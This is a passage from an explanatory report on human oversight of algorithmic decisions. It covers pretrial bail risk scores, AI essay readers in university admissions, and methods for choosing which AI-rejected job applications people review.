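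The better judges made better use of facts that the score left out. They gave more weight to warnings in the report, such as a threat to a victim, and less to an out-of-state address, which does little to predict misconduct. They also imposed treatment or counselling more often and cash bail less often. The weaker judges overreacted to irrelevant events. They detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release. In a survey, they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money.

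These results seem to contradict those from Dane County, where following the PSA automatically would have produced more unnecessary bail orders than the commissioners did. The two studies tested different scores and made different comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA with Dane County's own table, so a harsh table made the PSA's results worse. Angelova and colleagues removed the effect of harshness by matching the algorithm to each judge's release rate. A score can rank defendants better than a judge does and still produce worse decisions if the local table recommends bail too readily.

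### What happens when judges follow the recommendations more often

*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared judges who often accepted recommendations for release with judges who seldom did. Fifteen percent of judges accepted them less than 40 percent of the time, and 22 percent accepted them more than 70 percent of the time. Judges who often accepted them released more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom did, but their defendants did not reoffend at a higher rate. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller among judges who followed the recommendations more often.

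The researchers conclude that if the reluctant judges followed the recommendations more often, more people could go free and racial disparities would shrink, with no effect on public safety. This is good evidence against much of the extra detention but weaker evidence for the score, because a judge who accepts more release recommendations is also a more lenient judge. A lenient judge who never looked at the scores might have had similar results.

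Judges in New York City follow the recommendations even less often. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, by the Data Collaborative for Justice, a research centre at John Jay College, covers 251,917 arraignments between 2021 and 2023. The city's tool estimates only whether someone will return to court, and it recommended release without conditions in 88 percent of cases. The centre's *Release Assessment Report* (2025) compares the tool's recommendations with judges' decisions.

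| Charge | Tool recommended release without conditions | Judge granted it |
|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 78% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 42% |
| Violent felony | 79% | 25% |

A judge who refused did not necessarily jail the person, since the judge could also order supervised release. The pattern fits Kleinberg and colleagues' finding that judges in the same city put too much weight on the current charge. But judges may legitimately care about the seriousness of a charge for reasons other than court attendance, so some of these refusals may reflect a different aim rather than a mistaken prediction.

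The RAND results suggest that greater use of recommendations would reduce racial disparities, but this will not be true of every judge. In the mid-Atlantic city, about a third of judges, when they overrode the algorithm, produced smaller gaps than it did between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to misbehave. Judges who predicted more accurately also tended to produce smaller gaps.

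### Objections to the scores

Critics object that uneven policing distorts both the criminal records that go into a score and the rearrests it predicts. One reply is that a judge without a score would read the same records. Another is that courts can rely more on predictions of missed court dates, which depend less on where police patrol. The records are still biased in either case, and a score can make them look more objective than they are.

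Police sometimes overbook, meaning they book a person on a more serious charge than the evidence will support, and prosecutors later reduce or drop the charge. A violent charge adds points towards the PSA's violence flag, so an inflated one can affect bail before a prosecutor corrects it. The PSA's other two scores do not use the current charge. Removing the violence flag would not solve the problem, because judges also consider the charge themselves and often give it too much weight.

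Violence is also hard to predict because it is rare. About 6 percent of defendants in the first-year Dane County data had a new violent arrest or citation. Suppose 60 of 1,000 defendants would have one, and a tool flags half of them and a tenth of the rest. It would flag 30 people correctly and 94 wrongly, so about three quarters of those flagged would have no new violent arrest or citation. Supporters can fairly answer that a flagged person is still much riskier than average, and that a judge who relies on instinct has the same difficulty predicting a rare event. A flag alone is a poor reason to jail someone, though it may be a good reason for closer supervision.

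Risk scores are generally only moderately accurate. Researchers often test them by pairing a defendant who misbehaved with one who did not and checking how often the first has the higher score. Guessing would be right half the time. In a systematic review of six pretrial tools, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the scores were right between 64 and 73 percent of the time. The review found that the tools generally predicted about equally well across racial groups, although three of its 11 studies found lower accuracy for defendants of colour. Equal accuracy on one measure does not guarantee fairness on others, because when two groups have different rearrest rates, an imperfect score normally cannot be equally reliable for both and also make mistakes about both at the same rate.

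Tools built with newer AI might do better, but few courts seem to use them. Most tools in use rely on older statistical methods, and the only deployed machine-learning system Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify advises Pennsylvania's parole board, which does not decide bail. Their review mostly covers research published up to 2025. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a language model, Meta's Llama 3, on the Dane County cases. They gave it the facts the PSA uses and asked whether to require cash bail, and it recommended unnecessary cash bail more often than the commissioners imposed it. Llama 3 dates from 2024 and received only a short list of facts, so the test is weak evidence of what current models could do with a full case file.

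### *State v. Loomis* and the judge's discretion

The best-known American ruling on risk scores concerns sentencing. Eric Loomis received a six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin after the judge had seen his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker kept its formula secret. He argued that the use of the score violated his right to due process because he could not challenge its accuracy. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider such scores as long as they did not determine the sentence, and required written warnings about the tool's limits. The court relied heavily on the judge's freedom to weigh other information and disagree with the score.

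People often apply similar reasoning to bail. Greiner and colleagues describe the PSA as "one tool in the toolbox" and stress that the judicial officer always makes the decision. The PSA's formula is public, so Loomis's complaint about secrecy does not apply. But a defendant at a bail hearing has not been convicted, and may get only a few minutes of a judge's attention. A judge's freedom to disagree with the score protects that defendant only if the judge can tell when the score is wrong, and most judges in the mid-Atlantic city apparently could not.

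### What a required judge adds

No American court in these studies let software decide bail alone. The experiments therefore show what happens when a judge receives a score, but researchers have to estimate what would happen if software replaced the judge. Their estimates differ between Dane County and the mid-Atlantic city.

All the judges in that city worked under the same law, saw the same kind of report and had the same power to override it. Requiring human review did not make them equally good. Their performance was fairly stable. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, judges who did well in the first half tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance.

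A court could therefore learn something about its judges by tracking their overrides, although the estimates for any one judge are imprecise. It could use the results to teach judges which facts outside the score deserve attention, such as whether a defendant can afford bail. Angelova and colleagues also raise the possibility of restricting the discretion of judges who continue to do badly. Employers would find this tracking much harder, because recruiters rarely receive applications at random.

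## How universities combine human and AI readers

Virginia Tech uses AI as a second reader, whereas a bail judge receives a score and then decides alone. At Virginia Tech, a person and a language model each grade the same application essay, and another person reviews it if the two grades differ widely. Other universities use software to score applicants' grammar or to interview them about their research.

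### Virginia Tech's two-reader rule

Applicants to Virginia Tech write four short essays. Until 2025, two people scored each essay on a 12-point scale, and a third read it if the two scores were more than four points apart. For the 2025–26 cycle, Virginia Tech replaced one of the two readers with a language model. A second person now reads the essay if the human and AI scores differ by more than two points. Admissions staff make every final decision, and they also weigh courses, grades and personal qualities, according to Common App's *Virginia Tech* page.

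Virginia Tech's *FAQs* say the model is used to confirm the human reader's score. A team led by Louis Hickman, a psychologist at the university, developed the model. Gecker reports that the team trained it on past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric.

The university had received a record 57,622 first-year applications for about 7,000 places in fall 2025, up 10.2 percent from the previous year. At two minutes an essay, one person would need about 7,700 hours to read all four essays from every applicant. Juan Espinoza, the vice provost for enrollment management, told Gecker that the AI would save at least 8,000 hours. Dropping one of the two human readings saves roughly that much, before subtracting the time spent on essays that need a second person.

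Suppose an essay deserves a 9. The table shows what happens when one or both readers underrate it.

| Error | Human score | AI score | Gap | Does a second person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human takes off three points | 6 | 9 | 3 | Yes |
| The AI takes off three points | 9 | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| The human takes off two points | 7 | 9 | 2 | No |
| Both take off three points | 6 | 6 | 0 | No |

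With two human readers and the old four-point threshold, none of these gaps would have led to another reading, so the new rule is better at catching a lapse by one reader. However, it cannot catch an error that both readers make. If an applicant approaches the main point slowly, as people do where they grew up, both readers may take off three points for the unfamiliar style, leaving no gap to trigger another reading.

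Two human readers can also share a dislike of a writing style. Suppose 40 percent of Virginia Tech's readers would mark a certain style down. Two readers picked at random would both do so for 16 percent of essays in that style. If the AI model always marks the style down, the human and the model will agree on a low score for 40 percent of those essays. If the model never does, they will never agree on a low score, and every human who takes off three points will trigger another reading. The rule for triggering another reading works best when the model's scoring patterns differ from the staff's, but a model trained on past readers' scores may have picked up their patterns.

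The first full cycle under the new rule is over, but the university's announcement and FAQs date from before it began. EDUCAUSE's *Behind the Algorithm* (2026) describes a September 2026 conference session on the "outcomes observed" at Virginia Tech and Georgia Tech, without giving any results. The most useful figures would be how often a second person read an essay and whether that person supported the first person's score or the AI's.

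### UNC, Caltech and the abandoned GRADE system

UNC's software grades only the quality of the writing. The Daily Tar Heel's *UNC confirms admissions essays are reviewed by Durham-based company's technology* (2025) identifies it as Project Essay Grade, made by Measurement Incorporated. It compares an essay's features with those of essays that people have already graded, and predicts the score a person would give. UNC trained it on scores from its strongest evaluators, whose own preferences presumably influenced those scores. Officials told The Daily Tar Heel that readers can override a score and that UNC does not use scores to eliminate applicants in a first round. The university budgeted at most $53,000 for the service in 2024–25.

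UNC also uses AI to provide what its website calls "data points" about transcripts. It dropped its two short-answer questions for 2026–27, according to *2026-27 UNC Chapel Hill Supplemental Essays*, a guide by the consultancy College Transitions. That leaves the main Common App essay for the software and the human reader to judge.

Caltech uses AI to collect evidence that was not in the original application, as recruiters do with AI interviews. Applicants who submit a research project upload it to a chatbot, which interviews them about it on video, and faculty members review the interview. Ashley Pallie, the admissions director, told Gecker that the aim is to find out whether a student can "claim this research intellectually".

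In 2013, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin tried a system called GRADE to score applicants to its PhD programme. Austin Waters and Risto Miikkulainen, who built it, trained it on the admissions committee's past decisions, so the score estimated how likely the committee was to admit someone. Reviewers could then spend less time on clear cases and more on borderline ones. Waters and Miikkulainen reported that this cut reviewing time by at least 74 percent. The department dropped GRADE in 2020 and said it had become hard to maintain. Critics objected that a model trained on past decisions would repeat past biases.

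| System | What the software decides | What a person reads |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia Tech | An essay score, and through the gap rule whether a second person reads the essay | Every essay once, and some twice |
| UNC | A writing score from one to four | Every essay and the rest of the file |
| Caltech | What to ask the applicant about a research project | The interview, reviewed by faculty |
| GRADE (abandoned) | A predicted committee score, which affected how closely people reviewed the file | The file, in more or less depth |

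At North Carolina State University, AI summarises key data from the application and transcript, and a person then reads the essay and considers the whole application, an official told ABC11. A summary doesn't score the applicant, but it can leave out a fact that would have changed the reader's mind.

### Can a model grade applicants fairly?

Researchers can easily test the objection to GRADE by adding a known bias to past scores and checking whether a model learns it. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) did this in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, using 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy that admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They raised men's scores, lowered women's, and trained a model to predict the altered scores from the text of the applications. When the average change reached 2.5 points in each direction, the model's top-ranked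 fifth of applicants included almost no women.

Even after the researchers removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues, a model given one man's file and one woman's could identify which was which about 81 percent of the time. A rubric worked much better. The researchers had language models rate each application on 396 measures that admissions officers considered important, such as calculus grades and the strength of recommendation letters, and based predictions only on those ratings. The share of women near the top stayed stable even when the bias was large. The rubric took a lot of work to build, and biased scores can still distort how much each measure counts. If women do more public service, for example, a model trained on scores biased against women may give public service too little weight.

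Personal qualities are harder to grade than grammar, but the evidence that AI can grade them is fairly encouraging. *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*, a 2023 paper co-written by Hickman, describes language models trained on people's ratings of application essays for traits such as leadership and perseverance (CU Boulder, *Should AI read your college essay?*). The models reproduced the human ratings across demographic groups, and in a national sample of 309,594 applicants their scores helped predict who would graduate within six years. The scores were therefore useful, but the human ratings they matched may still be unfair.

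General-purpose chatbots can be biased for or against particular groups of writers. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), researchers gave GPT-4o essays from a collection of more than 25,000. When it guessed whether a writer was a native English speaker, it was right 75 to 87 percent of the time. On some sets of essays, its scoring errors for non-native writers were larger when it had identified them as non-native. But in *Fairness vs. Overcorrection*, which tested ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 on writing by 652 adolescents, adding demographic details raised the scores of several groups. Both experiments used models that are now old, and neither used admissions essays.

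Language models already agree with human graders well enough to replace one of them on many tasks. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), researchers replaced one human grader with a language model on student work in economics and medical education. On 91 of the 103 criteria, agreement among the graders did not fall. The researchers still advise checking a model against human graders on each task and criterion before using it, because the best set-up varies.

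High agreement also has a drawback. The same researchers found that language models tended to agree with each other more than human graders did, and *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) reports a similar pattern for essays by graduate students writing in a second language. These findings support critics who fear that AI readers will impose a uniform taste, a form of algorithmic monoculture in admissions. Virginia Tech's 200 human readers presumably disagree more than AI readers would about what makes a good essay.

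### When applicants use AI too

Many of the essays these systems grade now contain text written by AI. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, examined 7,462 applications to a public policy master's programme. A commercial detector flagged at least one essay as mainly AI-written for 56 percent of 2025 applicants, although the programme banned such essays. The detector flagged almost none of the essays submitted before ChatGPT came out, so false alarms were probably rare.

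Essay quality rose after ChatGPT's release, mostly in grammar, style and clarity. UNC's software measures similar qualities, so a high score on them is now weaker evidence of how well an applicant writes alone.

Better essays did not help the applicants who used AI. In 2023 and 2024, each AI-written essay was associated with a chance of admission 1.5 percentage points lower than that of applicants with similar records. The typical AI user submitted between two and three such essays, which lowered the estimated chance by about 3.5 points in total. The programme did not run essays through a detector, so the researchers asked five admissions officers to rate essays and guess which ones AI had written. Officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for the essays' quality. But the researchers' detector classified about a third of the suspected essays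 as human-written, so some honest applicants probably receive lower ratings because officers wrongly suspect them.

Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, studied 81,663 applications to a selective American university and found that low-income applicants, defined as those with a fee waiver, were more likely to rely heavily on AI. They counted applicants as heavy users if a detector estimated that the AI share of their essay was above 13 percent, so many of these essays were far from wholly AI-written. In the 2023–24 cycle, 22.7 percent of low-income applicants were heavy users, compared with 18.7 percent of the rest. About 40 percent of each group showed no sign of AI use. The researchers suggest that AI takes the place of the tutors and essay coaches that richer families can pay for.

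AI use was also associated with a larger disadvantage for low-income applicants. Those with an estimated AI share of 20 percent had about 33 percent lower odds of being admitted or waitlisted than low-income applicants with the same credentials and no detected AI use. For other applicants, the difference was about 17 percent. Shorter essays explained some of the gap between the two groups, but most of it remained unexplained. The researchers suspect that readers judge AI-assisted writing differently depending on who submits it. Their data cannot prove this, because applicants who rely on AI may also have had less to write about, and the detector is more reliable for groups than for individuals.

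An AI reader might score these essays higher than a human would. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reviews earlier research in which language models tended to score AI-generated text above human writing. Under Virginia Tech's rule, if the model gave a polished AI-written essay a 9 and a suspicious human gave it a 6, a second person would read it and might be just as suspicious. If the first human reader liked the polish and also gave it a 9, the essay would get a high score without another look. A student who wrote a plainer essay without help would be at a disadvantage.

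### The universities' case

Universities argue that human readers get tired and are inconsistent. "The AI does not get tired. It doesn't get grumpy," Espinoza told Gecker. Ava Butzu, a former admissions counsellor at the University of Michigan, told The Daily Tar Heel that reading applications for 40 hours a week from November to February could be exhausting. UNC officials say that their software scores more consistently than people do and frees readers to concentrate on what applicants have to say.

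Speed also benefits applicants. Virginia Tech expected to send decisions in late January 2026, a month sooner than usual, which gives families more time to compare offers. The university also says AI lets it avoid raising application fees. These are good reasons to use AI somewhere in the process, but a university can handle a large number of applications without having AI grade essays. Michigan received more than 105,000 applications in 2023–24, far more than Virginia Tech, and a counsellor there confirmed in early 2025 that it did not use AI to review them.

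The value of consistency also depends on the standard a reader applies. A model that undervalues a writing style will do so in all 57,622 applications, while a tired person may underrate a few dozen essays, a mistake that a different reader will often catch.

### Anchoring and secrecy

Critics also worry about anchoring, in which people who see a score shift their own judgement towards it, as recruiters did in some hiring experiments. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested this at a highly selective American university in 2022. The researchers built two models, about equally accurate, that scored each applicant's chance of admission from 1 to 10. For each of 19,545 applicants, they randomly chose which model's score admissions officers would see. The two scores differed for about 73 percent of applicants.

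Where the two scores disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4 percent of applicants when officers saw the higher score and 4.0 percent when they saw the lower one. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. This is the best evidence that experienced readers do not simply follow a score, but the true difference could be as large as one percentage point. With so few places available, that would raise an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter. The officers may also have ignored the scores, in which case the software had little effect, good or bad.

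Anchoring could be stronger at Virginia Tech, where another person reads the essay only if the first reader's score differs from the AI's by more than two points. A reader who saw the AI's score first could avoid a second reading by staying close to it. The university does not say in its announcement or FAQs whether readers see the AI's score before giving their own.

Secrecy makes it harder to check how universities combine human and AI readers. UNC had scored essays with software for more than five years before its student newspaper, The Daily Tar Heel, reported it. One student, who learned of it only after UNC had accepted her, told the paper she wished the university had been more open. Virginia Tech did better by announcing its system before applications opened. Espinoza said that several other colleges were interested but wanted to see how people reacted first.

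Applicants also know little about how universities respond to suspected AI writing. If a reader privately marks down an essay, the applicant has nothing to contest. In *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage*, Anderson (2026), who teaches writing to applicants who are low-income or the first in their families to go to college, calls on admissions offices to disclose their policies on AI detection.

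### Few results on who gets in and how they do

The graduation study comes closest to showing that AI scores can help universities choose students, but it tested only whether the scores predict graduation, not whether admissions officers choose better with them. The 2022 experiment measured only who was admitted, and it had no comparison group of applicants without scores.

Virginia Tech could compare students admitted before and after the two-reader rule, but it moved its early deadline in the same year, and its applicants may have changed too. It also cannot see how the applicants it refused would have done, a problem known as selective labels. The first students admitted under the rule enrolled in the fall of 2026, so even their first-year grades will not be complete until 2027.

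## Which cases reviewers see and how review can be made independent

The screen in the hiring example rejected 8,300 of 10,000 applicants, 200 of them wrongly. An employer that wants reviewers to find those 200 has to choose which files they open. The figures below assume that a careful reading takes five minutes and that reviewers overturn 60 percent of wrongful rejections and 5 percent of correct ones. These assumptions are illustrative and not based on measurements.

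### What each arrangement costs

| Files reviewed | Number | Hours | Wrongful rejections among them | Qualified people recovered | Unqualified people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shortlist | 1,700 | 142 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All rejections | 8,300 | 692 | 200 | 120 | 405 |
| Rejections where the applicant asks | 870 | 73 | 60 | 36 | 41 |
| A random 5% of rejections | 415 | 35 | 10 | 6 | 20 |
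| The 415 rejections nearest the cut-off | 415 | 35 | 52 | 31 | 18 |

Reading every rejection would take one person about four months. The reviewer would recover 120 qualified people but also wrongly pass 405 unqualified ones, or 5 percent of the 8,100 who were correctly rejected. Interviewing all 525 for an hour each would take almost as long as the reading.

A second reader could reduce the number of unqualified additions. Suppose another person, with the same error rates, reads the 525 files without knowing why they were selected, and an applicant advances only if both readers agree. This takes 44 more hours and cuts the unqualified additions from 405 to about 20, but only 72 of the 200 qualified applicants now advance.

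The row for review on request assumes that 30 percent of wrongly rejected applicants ask for review, compared with 10 percent of other rejected applicants. Real rates could be far lower. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that people may not object because they don't know the procedure or fear that it will count against them, so a small number of requests does not show that the screen is accurate.

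A random sample is too small to correct many errors, but if the auditors judge accurately, it can give a rough estimate of how common errors are, like the 400 random interviews described earlier. Reviewers with the assumed error rates would instead mark about 26 of the 415 sampled files as wrongful rejections, which would suggest a total of more than 500. An audit therefore needs more accurate judgement than routine review, for example from two independent readers or an interview.

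### Files near the cut-off

If scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier, wrongful rejections are most common just below the cut-off. The 415 highest-scoring rejections include about 52 of the 200 wrongful rejections, five times as many as a random sample of the same size. Reviewing the 2,130 highest-scoring rejections would take 178 hours and cover 150 of the 200. Reviewers would recover 90 people, three quarters of the number they would recover by reading every rejected file, in about a quarter of the time.

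Reviewing a band of scores near the cut-off catches the screen's mistakes only if they fall within that band. A rule against employment gaps rejects an applicant who stopped work to look after a parent, however good the rest of her file is, so she may score far below the cut-off. A screen that badly underrates one kind of applicant will also put many of them far below the band. An employer that reviews a band should still check some lower-scoring files at random, because it won't otherwise find these errors.

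People who check AI output seem to use similar methods. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 experienced graders had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers graded by AI. Most began by regrading everything and found this inefficient. They then proposed focusing on borderline grades, answers about which the AI was least confident, and extreme cases such as zero or full marks, where they expected more mistakes. The workshops did not measure whether these choices caught more errors.

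### Files on which two judges disagree

Another method is to get two separate judgements and send the case to a third reviewer if they differ. Virginia Tech does something similar with essay scores. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a version in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and, when the two disagree, a second person decides. They compared this with the usual arrangement, where one person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision.

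The researchers tested the new arrangement on existing data rather than live. They took more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrest, and calculated what different pairs of people would have decided. Separate judgements did better in all ten datasets, by an average of about 4.5 percentage points. None of the datasets involved hiring, and the people who predicted rearrest were members of the public, not judges.

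Suppose two people are each right 75 percent of the time, the AI is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The second person decides the cases where the first person and the AI disagree. The first person and the AI are both right in 60 percent of cases. In another 11 percent, the first person is right, the AI is wrong, and the second person sides with the first. In 15 percent, the first person is wrong, the AI is right, and the second person sides with the AI. The final decision is therefore right in about 86 percent of cases. If one person received the AI's advice instead, and responded to it as people did in the datasets, the decision would be right in about 79 percent of cases.

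The actual gain was smaller, partly because the errors were not independent. Cases the AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person chose the right answer only 47 percent of the time, whereas people who saw the AI's wrong advice kept their own correct answer 80 percent of the time. Separate judgements still did better overall because the AI was right in 77 percent of cases, and people who initially disagreed with its correct advice adopted it only 34 percent of the time.

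The method takes a large employer a lot of staff time because someone has to read every file to find the disagreements. In the datasets, a second person then had to judge between 22 and 49 percent of cases. At those rates, 10,000 applications would take roughly 1,000 to 1,250 hours. The method suits admissions better because staff already read each essay. A bail court could also use it, but finding a second judge might keep a defendant in jail longer.

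A cheaper option is for an employer to run two screening programs and have people read only the files on which the programs disagree. Like Virginia Tech's rule, this would miss any error that both make. There seems to be no published test of how many wrongful rejections this method would find in hiring.

### Learning to defer

In learning to defer, developers train a model to decide which cases it should handle and which a person should. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) sets out the underlying rule that the best policy sends each case to whichever of the two has the lower expected loss from errors.

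Suppose software misjudges 5 percent of applicants with conventional careers and a recruiter misjudges 10 percent. For applicants with long career gaps, the software misjudges 30 percent and the recruiter 15 percent. If all errors are equally serious, the software should decide the conventional cases and the recruiter should decide those with gaps. A rule that sends recruiters only the applicants who score near the cut-off would not necessarily send them the applicants with gaps, because it ignores whether a person would do better.

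To train such a model, developers need to know how often the software and the recruiter are wrong about each kind of applicant. Because of selective labels, employers rarely know this. If developers used recruiters' past decisions as the right answers, the recruiters would appear never to make mistakes, and the model would learn to defer to them far too often.

Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, identify two other practical problems. Existing methods need a lot of training data labelled by every expert and must be retrained when the experts change, such as when a recruiter leaves. Their alternative uses a model's uncertainty to choose an expert and needs up to 91.3 percent fewer labels from each, but they tested it on images, not job applications.

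Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) object in *To Ask or Not to Ask* that learning to defer has either the person or the model decide each case. A recruiter may know what an unfamiliar qualification involves, for example, without being better placed to decide the whole case. Their method lets a second model combine the expert's input with the data. This could improve predictions, but it would not count as human review because software would make the decision.

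### Changing a characteristic and scoring again

Counterfactual testing applies the name-changing test described earlier to an applicant's recorded sex, race or age group. If changing one of these turns a rejection into a pass, a person should review the case.

In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) tested this on public data about real people, not hiring records. One dataset came from the American census and the other from COMPAS, the criminal risk tool. Barach trained a simple model to predict which people in the census data earned more than $50,000, and treated a prediction of high income as passing a job screen.

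In the census test, 0.9 percent of decisions were rejections that would have become passes if the model had treated the person as a member of the favoured groups. Barach ranked all decisions by how much this change moved the model's score. Reviewing the top 5 percent found 55 percent of the people harmed in this way, compared with 6 percent for a random selection. But reviewers would have to read 34 percent of decisions to find 80 percent of these people, and 54 percent to find 90 percent.

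The result is less impressive than it sounds because the test defines who was harmed. Anyone who can run the software twice can list every rejection that changes, so an employer could find all of them by reviewing that 0.9 percent directly. The test also counts people as harmed whenever the characteristic changed the model's decision, whether or not they were qualified. Ranking decisions by their distance from the cut-off also worked fairly well. Given one decision that a characteristic had changed and one that it hadn't, this ranking put the changed one first 88 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for Barach's method.

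Like the name-changing test, this test misses bias that enters through other information. Reversing every decision that changed in the test raised the ratio of women's selection rate to men's from 0.08 to 0.45, well below the four-fifths threshold. Barach attributes the remaining gap to features such as education and working hours, which differ between groups.

### When an interview answer proves too little

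A screen can also withhold a decision because the applicant has not given enough evidence. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, tested this on 540 interview answers for jobs in software engineering, customer support and operations. A language model wrote all the answers, so the study had no real applicants.

The evaluating software decided whether an answer showed competence or poor practice on each of three criteria, or gave too little evidence to tell. An applicant who doesn't mention testing code, for example, may still be able to do it. The strictest version rejected an answer only if a quotation supported a finding of poor practice, passed it only if quotations showed competence on all three criteria, and deferred the rest. It also compared three wordings of the same answer and deferred all three unless they got the same decision.

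Alsayed compared the software's decisions on 216 final test answers with reference judgements made largely by AI.

| Method | Answers decided | Decisions that differed from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical scores | 71% | 3 of 154 |
| Classifying the evidence | 93% | 9 of 200 |
| Also checking quotations | 90% | 8 of 195 |
| Also checking different wordings | 85% | 7 of 184 |

The check on wording deferred 11 more answers, and the software's original decision had matched the reference on ten of them, so a person would have reviewed 11 cases to catch one disagreement. In an earlier round, the software's decision had differed from the reference on 11 of the 26 extra deferrals, so the check may work better on some questions than others. The references are weak evidence of the truth, because models from the same family wrote the answers and produced most of the references.

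Alsayed also warns that "DEFER is not equivalent to effective human oversight". Someone has to be responsible for the deferred case and able to get more evidence, and the applicant needs a way to challenge a doubtful judgement. Otherwise the employer has only moved the uncertainty to another part of the process, and if it never reviews the deferred cases, it has in effect rejected those applicants.

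### Who handles a doubtful case

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for designing oversight, uses an invented hiring case to examine who could be responsible. Applicants record answers to interview questions, and software transcribes the answers and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for people whose first language is not English, and those errors can lower the score.

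Three kinds of overseer watch for the problem:

- A hiring manager checks individual applicants, with a tool that warns of poor audio and transcription errors. The manager can ignore the score and assess the applicant independently.
- A technician looks for changes in scores across groups of applicants, and can stop the software.
- A compliance officer decides whether a reported problem is a matter of fairness, and can also stop the software.

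The audio warning is useful for choosing cases to review because it does not depend on the score. It can flag an applicant whom the software rejected with high confidence after getting their words wrong. The technician can find patterns that are not visible in any single file, such as the adverse impact in the pymetrics data.

Gaube and colleagues found that writing down these roles exposed a risk that each of the two designated overseers would assume the other would act. The example doesn't fully solve this, because it leaves interventions to each overseer's discretion and doesn't set the number of transcription errors at which the manager must disregard the score. The manager also reports to a group leader and is responsible for finishing the task quickly, which discourages careful checking. The example shows how to plan oversight, but no employer has tested whether the plan works.

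### Judging before seeing the score

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several ways to prevent rubber-stamping, including making reviewers record their own judgement before they see the recommendation. The best evidence for this is Berger and colleagues' comparison, although it did not cover hiring. Their results also suggest that a different person should settle any disagreement, since people who had already made up their minds often ignored good advice.

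If reviewers know that every file they see is a rejection, they know the software's decision even when the label is hidden. An employer could mix in some files that the software passed. Adding 100 of these to a sample of 415 rejected files would take about eight more hours of review, and would also let the employer check whether reviewers apply the same standard to both groups.

### The original file, enough time and the power to decide

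Reviewers need the original evidence to notice the software's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined staff who decided which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault caused some of the risk scores they saw to be miscalculated, and staff were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones. They could still see the correct information in their records, which probably helped. The study did not compare them with staff who lacked those records, so it can't show how much access helped.

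A summary or a few quotations are a poor substitute for the file. In Alsayed's final test, almost every quotation the software relied on appeared in the answer, but the software may still have misinterpreted them. Explanations of the AI's reasoning are not a substitute either. In one of Berger and colleagues' datasets, expert dermatologists did no better when the AI's advice came with an explanation than when it came without one.

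At 15 seconds a file, a reviewer could open all 8,300 rejections in 35 hours, the time it would take to read 415 carefully. The employer could then claim to review every rejection, but 15 seconds is too short to assess a career. Graders in Faas and colleagues' workshops had about 15 seconds for each answer, and some reported stress and frustration. The workshops did not compare different time limits, and there seems to be no field experiment in hiring that shows how much more reviewers catch when they have longer.

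*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that an effective overseer must be able to make a relevant change, which is true almost by definition. A reviewer who can only add a note to a rejected file can't help the applicant. But *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) points out that officials in criminal justice already have the power to override algorithms, and often use it in ways that make decisions worse. The results from bail courts support this. Reviewers may also not use their authority if they lose a bonus for working slowly or fear annoying the manager who chose the filter. There is little evidence on how much protecting them from such pressure would improve their decisions.

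### Planted test cases

An employer can test whether reviewers catch errors by planting files for which it already knows the right decision. It might disguise the applications of 40 successful employees, label them "not recommended" and mix them with ordinary files. If a reviewer overrules the label on 24 of them, the estimated catch rate is 60 percent, although with so few files the true rate could be between about 43 and 75 percent. The employer would also need to plant files from clearly unqualified people, because otherwise a reviewer who passed everyone would get a perfect score.

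*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) used this method with people who supervised an AI agent on programming tasks. The researchers planted obvious and hidden defects in some tasks. They recorded how thorough participants thought they had been, what participants did to check the work and whether they fixed the hidden defect. Measuring these separately matters because a reviewer can feel careful, or spend a long time on a file, and still miss the error.

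Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with tests of whether reviewers notice mistakes. A checklist can confirm only that reviewers had training and a way to stop the software. Tests cost more, and their results may not apply to another job or a new version of the software. They also depend on the employer to make the planted files realistic. If those files are modelled on successful employees, they may resemble the people the screen already favours, so the test should include unusual careers.

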